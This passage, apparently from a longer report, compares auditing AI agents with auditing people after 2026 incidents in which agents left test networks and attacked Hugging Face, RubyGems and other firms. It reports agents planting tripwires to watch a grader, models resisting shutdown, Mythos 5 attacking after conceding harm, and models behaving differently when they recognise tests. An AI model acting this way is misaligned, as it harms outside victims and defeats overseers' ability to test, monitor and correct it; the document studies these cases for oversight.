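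Those topics require more than the records of one incident. To look for a pattern, investigators need to search transcripts from other periods, using criteria they can inspect. At OpenAI, METR asked for broader data after each of its first two visits, and got a nearly complete set only on the third. To find out what else the agents would do, investigators need to run the same version of the model in altered circumstances. OpenAI made this impossible by locking its model away. A company can have good security reasons for restricting such a model, but it could keep a copy for investigators to use under supervision. To answer the question about training, investigators need earlier versions of the model and details of how the company trained it, which neither METR nor AISI had.

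METR's agreement with Anthropic, which covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, partly addresses the first of these. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of AISI's own incident for a separate review.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator already on site when an incident occurred could ask the company to preserve the model and its logs before anyone deleted or restricted them, and would not have to learn how the company's systems work in two days. But embedded evaluators may not be free to publish what they find. OpenAI could redact METR's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report. If embedded evaluators work under similar terms, a company will still be able to withhold their explanation of an incident when it disagrees with them.

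## How people acting under orders are audited, and how far the comparison holds

Suppose the company had hired a person to test its billing system, and she left the test network and copied the configuration file. Nobody could read the reason from her brain or put her in the same situation a hundred times to see whether she did it again. Her manager would study the logs, ask her to explain herself, compare her answer with her messages and decide whether to keep her. Employers, courts and auditors routinely deal with people this way, so it is fair to ask why anyone should demand more of a machine. The premise of this objection is true, because people are often opaque even to themselves.

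### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. If position had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only once or twice in a hundred such experiments. Yet no shopper mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked directly.

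Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their actions by applying a common-sense theory of why anyone would act that way, rather than by recalling how they decided. As evidence, they cited experiments in which outsiders who had only been told about the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. A sincere explanation may therefore be no more accurate than a stranger's guess.

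In a 2005 study in the journal *Science*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only about 13% of these trials. Including those who said later that something had seemed wrong raised the figure to about 26%. Some of the people who didn't notice justified their "choice" with details that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected, such as earrings.

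These were quick choices about things that hardly mattered to the people making them. An employee who agonises for an hour over whether to break a rule has more to remember. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more reliably during a task than afterwards. By analogy, an investigator should prefer a model's chain of thought to its later answers, although models leave causes of their behaviour out of both. The hint experiments on models use the same logic as the stocking experiment, but the tasks differ too much to compare the rates. It would be a mistake to treat human self-report as a reliable standard that models fail to meet.

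### How courts infer intent

In criminal law, a culpable state of mind usually separates a wrongful act from an innocent one, as Peterson and Nolette explain in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. Prosecutors can prove it with direct or circumstantial evidence, according to Just Security. *Mens ReAI?*, a newsletter essay, points out that this evidence is nearly always external, such as what a person wrote or said, and that the law does not require a brain scan. A prosecutor might show that the human tester wiped her command history or had asked a colleague whether anyone monitored the outside server.

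Courts manage with such evidence partly because they need to know less than the company does. They usually have to establish what the tester knew and intended, but not her motive. If she knew the server was off limits and deliberately entered it, she is equally guilty whether she wanted to finish the job or earn a bonus. The company needs to know her motive because the remedies differ. The courts' success at proving intent is therefore weak evidence that an outsider can verify which reason caused an action.

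The law's grades of culpability are still useful for describing AI incidents. The US Model Penal Code, a template for many state laws, distinguishes acting with purpose, with knowledge, recklessly and negligently. Courts can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said this requires believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Claude Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its target was real, but in one exchange it estimated a 5% chance that it was. If that estimate reflected its actual belief, the probability was too low for wilful blindness, though a person who attacked strangers at those odds could well be reckless.

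Prosecutors could not charge the model itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that AI agents lack the legal personhood, intent and capacity that criminal responsibility traditionally requires, and argues that granting them personhood would be impractical. Courts therefore have to look for intent in the people behind the agent. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act now that AI agents call that assumption into question.

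The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) is more confident that existing law is adequate. It cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act conviction of a man who had released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court accepted that car owners had adequately alleged intent even though the manufacturer had not meant its remote update to cause the damage.

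Both precedents fit an AI incident imperfectly. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update, so each intended the access if not the damage. A developer that told its agent to stay inside a test network intended neither. A prosecutor would have to argue that the developer knew such agents often get out, which has been easier to argue since the summer of 2026.

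Researchers have also tried to put numbers on an agent's intent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes examining an agent's software after an incident to judge whether it acted intentionally, negligently or by accident. The method compares the probability that the agent's policy leads to an outcome with the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could have achieved:

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

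The difference P_max − P_min, called the scope of agency, measures how much influence the agent had, and so how much confidence to place in the quotient. Suppose the agent in the test network could have made copying the file anything from 0% to 90% likely, and its policy made it 80% likely. The quotient is 0.89 and the scope is 0.9, which is good evidence that the agent was trying to get the file. No court could calculate this for a human defendant, but the calculation doesn't include what the agent believed it was allowed to do, so an agent that misread the rule would get the same score as one that defied it.

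### How auditors and employers cope

Financial auditors rely heavily on controls, such as a rule that large payments need two signatures. They check a sample to see whether people follow the rule. If 59 randomly chosen payments all have both signatures, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of payments lack one. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent's clean record, and in both cases the result gives little information about why the person or agent followed the rule.

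Auditors have to consider intent when they look for fraud. AS 2401, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on fraud in audits of US public companies, distinguishes fraud from error mainly by whether the action behind a misstatement was intentional. It also acknowledges that intent is often difficult to determine, especially for accounting estimates, and that auditors do not design an audit to determine it. Their duty is to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The company has to correct misstated accounts in either case.

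Auditors cannot observe intent directly, so they look for conditions that make fraud likely: pressure or incentive, opportunity, and an attitude that lets people rationalise it. They also check past estimates for bias. An honest accountant's errors should fall on both sides of the truth. If unbiased estimates are equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that ten independent ones all err towards higher profit is 1 in 1,024. AISI's count of Mythos 5's one-sided arguments relied on similar reasoning.

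Employers face a related difficulty, which economists call the principal–agent problem. The employer (the principal) cannot see how hard the employee (the agent) works, only a result that also depends on luck. In a standard model developed by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, the employee receives a fixed wage plus a share β of the result. The best share for the two of them together is

β = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

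where r is how much the employee dislikes risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the amount of luck in the result. If r and c are both 1, the share should be 80% when σ² is 0.25 but only 20% when it is 4. The noisier the outcome, the less sense it makes to pay for it, and the more the employer gains from watching the work directly.

Holmström and Milgrom warned in 1991 that if an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure, the employee will neglect the rest. A fixed wage and a ban on certain activities may then work better than a bonus. Developers who score a model on whether it retrieves a hidden file, and not on how, are likewise rewarding only the part that is easy to measure. The warning applies to any agent whose conduct follows the reward, even though Holmström and Milgrom built their theory for people who want money and dislike effort.

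### A field experiment on audits

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested how much audits change conduct in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to be told before construction began that they were certain to be audited.

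To measure theft without relying on the villages' accounts, he had engineers dig samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials in them, and surveyors collect local prices and wages. He counted the gap between the resulting cost estimate and the official cost as missing money. Without the promise of an audit, about 28% of spending on the roads was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

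The audits reduced theft without the engineers having to ask officials why they stole, which is good evidence that an institution can reduce misconduct without knowing why people commit it. But about a fifth of the money was still missing in villages where an audit was certain. Officials in those villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which an audit of the accounts was less likely to catch.

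An audit has worked if people behave better because they expect it. A test of an AI model, however, is meant to show how the model will behave elsewhere, and it fails to do so if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. A developer can benefit from deterrence, as the Indonesian government did, if it checks every job an agent does and lets the agent know this, but not if it tests a model before release and then watches it only occasionally.

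### Where people and AI systems differ

| What an investigator can use | With a person | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the decision | The person remembers the first time | Hundreds of re-runs from the same record, with edits |
| Looking inside | Brain scans cannot give the reason for a particular act | The developer can read and alter activations, but their meaning is often unclear |
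| Experience of similar minds | Auditors are people too | Only a rough guide |
| Past record | Usually covers the same person for years | Covers every copy, until the developer changes the model |
| Penalties | Dismissal, disgrace, prison | Retraining or withdrawal, with uncertain deterrent effect |

The largest advantage of auditing an AI system rather than a person is that investigators can re-run its decisions. Researchers can experiment on human decisions, but usually only by spreading the trials over many people. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent almost 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with typically white names received about 50% more calls than equivalent ones with typically Black names. This is strong evidence that names influenced employers as a group, but it doesn't show whether a name was the reason any particular applicant was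 rejected. If an AI system screens the résumés, an investigator can restore the original application, change the name and run the decision a thousand times. Re-runs, which an inquiry into a human hacker could not have used, gave Anthropic reason to revise its account of the July attacks.

The lack of a shared psychology is probably the largest disadvantage in auditing an AI. A manager who hears "I thought the rule didn't apply at weekends" can judge how plausible that is by imagining being in the same position. The manager also knows how someone who believed it would usually behave, such as whether they would have bothered to delete the log. While working, Mythos 5 almost never recognised the evidence that its surroundings were real, but a separate copy recognised most of that evidence when it judged each item alone. People have lapses of this kind too, but few managers would have predicted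 one so extreme.

The comparison is also weak on penalties. Auditors can assume that an accountant wants to avoid prison, but an overseer can't count on the threat of termination to deter a given model. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face case as having planted tripwires to observe the imagined grader for the others' benefit, although they understood that this could end their own runs. One concluded, "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The article warns against reading loyalty or fear of death into this. In other tests, models did act to prevent their own shutdown. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers it unclear what punishment would mean for an agent without a body.

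Safeguards that rely on differences between people may work less well with copies of the same model. Requiring two signatures protects a company because two employees are unlikely to share a weakness or agree to steal together. The auditing standard AS 2401 warns that collusion can lead an auditor to accept false evidence as persuasive. If one copy of a model makes a payment and another approves it, the second may accept whatever argument convinced the first, without any collusion.

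Institutions also cope with opacity by dividing work into steps that somebody can check. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, traces this to the growth of bureaucracy. An executive cannot oversee everything, so governments hire specialists and create bodies to audit the processes and the people who staff them. Schliesser expects language models to displace some of these steps as organisations redesign their work around the models. If an agent replaces a clerk, a supervisor and a cashier, the company loses the forms they used to pass to one another, which may weaken the human system of accountability where people propose to rely on it.

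### The double-standard debate

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand transparent algorithms often hold machines to a higher standard than they hold human decision-makers. We normally explain human decisions by citing beliefs and aims, without being asked for neural details. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations at a similar level should generally be enough for algorithms. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) illustrates this argument with a hiring committee, which may report that a candidate's references were unconvincing but never describes what happened in its members' brains.

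One reply defends the double standard. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some situations justify higher standards of transparency for algorithms than for people. There are good reasons to apply higher standards to AI agents. A bias in a widely used model affects every case the model handles, which is far more than a single biased official would handle. Stricter checks are also less burdensome to apply to a machine. For example, an agent can be re-run after an incident, and it would be odd to forgo that check merely because it is impossible with an employee.

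*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and aims may not always work for algorithms, because many people deny that current systems have any. It also argues that opaque decisions threaten people's ability to direct their own lives, whether a person or an algorithm makes them, and that this concern can set one standard for both. A rejected job applicant who is told she lacked experience can go and get some. But if the real reason was her postcode, the explanation has misled her, whether it came from a person or a model.

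On this view, people are owed a true account of the factors that made the difference, which is much closer to a causal reason than to a map of neurons. Zerilli and colleagues are right that it is too much to ask for a complete account of the mechanism behind most decisions. Their argument gives less support to accepting a model's own account without testing it. Committees can also mislead applicants about their reasons, as the stocking experiment suggests, but a committee's decision is much harder to test than a model's.

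An essay from Warwick Business School proposes questioning AI systems as people question one another, by asking for reasons, looking for inconsistencies, cross-examining, and asking what the system would say if an assumption changed. Inspecting a network's internals is unlikely to be practical on its own, according to the essay, because the network's computation is spread across a vast number of interacting parts. The essay argues that people make up explanations too, and that society copes because nobody has to take those explanations at face value.

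This is sensible advice for everyday use. A doctor who asks an AI assistant to defend a diagnosis may catch an error in a minute. But the essay accepts that AI systems lack the mental architecture people share, that a system could pass every such check while deceiving the questioner, and that understanding internal mechanisms still matters for safety. In the 2026 investigations, Mythos 5 attacked even after conceding under questioning that the attack would harm a real person, which is further reason for caution.

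Cross-examination also works differently on a model. A human witness has to keep each answer consistent with earlier ones. Investigators can put each question to a fresh copy of a model that has seen none of the others, which makes it hard for the model to adjust its story. But two copies may also contradict each other because a model's output is partly random or because the wording of the question changed, so an inconsistency is weaker evidence of lying than it would be from a human. Investigators can also test what the system would do under a different assumption by changing the assumption and running the system again.

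### The scrutable state

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that AI systems could eventually make government easier to check than human officials do. Caputo uses "scrutability" for how easily overseers can understand an official action and identify who is responsible for it.

Caputo's argument begins with the history of US agencies. From the railways onwards, government needed experts whose work judges and legislators could not assess, so courts settled for checking that agencies had kept records, given reasons and followed procedures. Caputo thinks these checks have become a burden. A recent revision of one air-pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. The checks also don't reveal how officials decide. When an examiner denies a disability claim, nobody can verify that the written reasons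 are the real ones, and skilled officials learn to write documents that survive review.

Caputo considers human minds "true black boxes", whereas researchers can inspect the mechanism of an AI system. If the methods for doing so mature, overseers might confirm that a system pursued its authorised objective and considered only what the law allows. Other AI systems could check every decision, while people can check only a sample, and courts could then rely less on paperwork.

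Caputo presents this as speculative and separates it from reforms that agencies could adopt sooner. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of any model it uses. A sufficiently important update would require a new legal process, which addresses the problem that the past record belongs to an earlier model. Internal units, government auditors and a central office for high-impact systems would share the auditing, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. US agencies have already reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact.

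The case that AI officials are easier to check than human ones is strongest when the question is whether a specific factor affected a specific decision. Caputo warns that a system may give a plausible rationale that had nothing to do with its decision, and recommends testing such rationales against its behaviour in similar cases. If a model denies a disability claim and cites a missing medical report, an auditor can add the report and run the claim again. Nobody can do this with a human examiner who has already seen the file, so on questions like this an AI official could be easier to check even with today's methods.

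The claim about objectives is much weaker. Caputo suggests that technical alignment can make a system pursue its assigned objectives because training has in some sense made them its own, whereas an employee has to be paid and supervised. He acknowledges that these techniques have known failures and may never verify goals reliably. Blind audits strongly support that caveat, since auditors missed most of the planted behaviours in the hardest AuditBench models. An overseer who relaxed the paperwork because of a claim about a model's aims would be replacing an imperfect check with one that nobody can yet perform.

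Caputo also accepts that the proposal fails unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what is overseen. Early figures range from a dollar or two for an automated search by Karvonen and colleagues to roughly $300 per transcript for METR at OpenAI.

A system that researchers could inspect may also stay closed to the people responsible for overseeing it. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* argues that AI in national security makes legal compliance harder because it shifts power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers. A Lawfare review of a book by Ashley Deeks says government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a security algorithm, especially if a private contractor trained it. Secrecy also protects human officials, but a lawyer can question a colleague directly, while they may need a contractor's permission to inspect a model's weights.

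### Accountability for systems that nobody can monitor

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter share Caputo's interest in scrutability but worry that it is declining. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined how to design agents that obey human laws, on the grounds that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. By November 2026 there were many examples of such acts. Besides the Hugging Face attack, *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems and a case where Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms. O'Keefe and Winter warn that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice scrutability for capability.

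This concern predates the incidents. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described written reasoning as an imperfect opportunity to catch an intent to misbehave, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might destroy that opportunity. The concern grew with the reports about GPT-6 Astra's architecture. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators at OpenAI, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far.

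Developers also have a financial reason to let models write out less of their reasoning. Inc. Russia reports an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra, which attributes the decline partly to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computation. A smaller model that writes at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, which matters to a company that answers millions of queries. An employer who stopped keeping minutes to save money would face a similar trade-off, but the employees could still testify about what happened.

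The warning is most persuasive when the same conduct could be innocent or not. With a human suspect, courts use letters, messages and witnesses to decide which it was. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR similarly learned from the agents' reasoning and messages that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. If a later model did the same thing without writing anything down, and its developer had locked the model away so that nobody could re-run it, investigators would have little more than a record of the break-in.

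Some kinds of accountability would be possible even then. Courts have long held employers liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, whether or not the employer was at fault. Lawmakers could make the companies that build or use AI agents liable in the same way, without requiring anyone to prove what the agent believed. The victims could then recover their losses, and the companies would have a reason to prevent the next attack, though paying damages would not help them work out how to change their agents.
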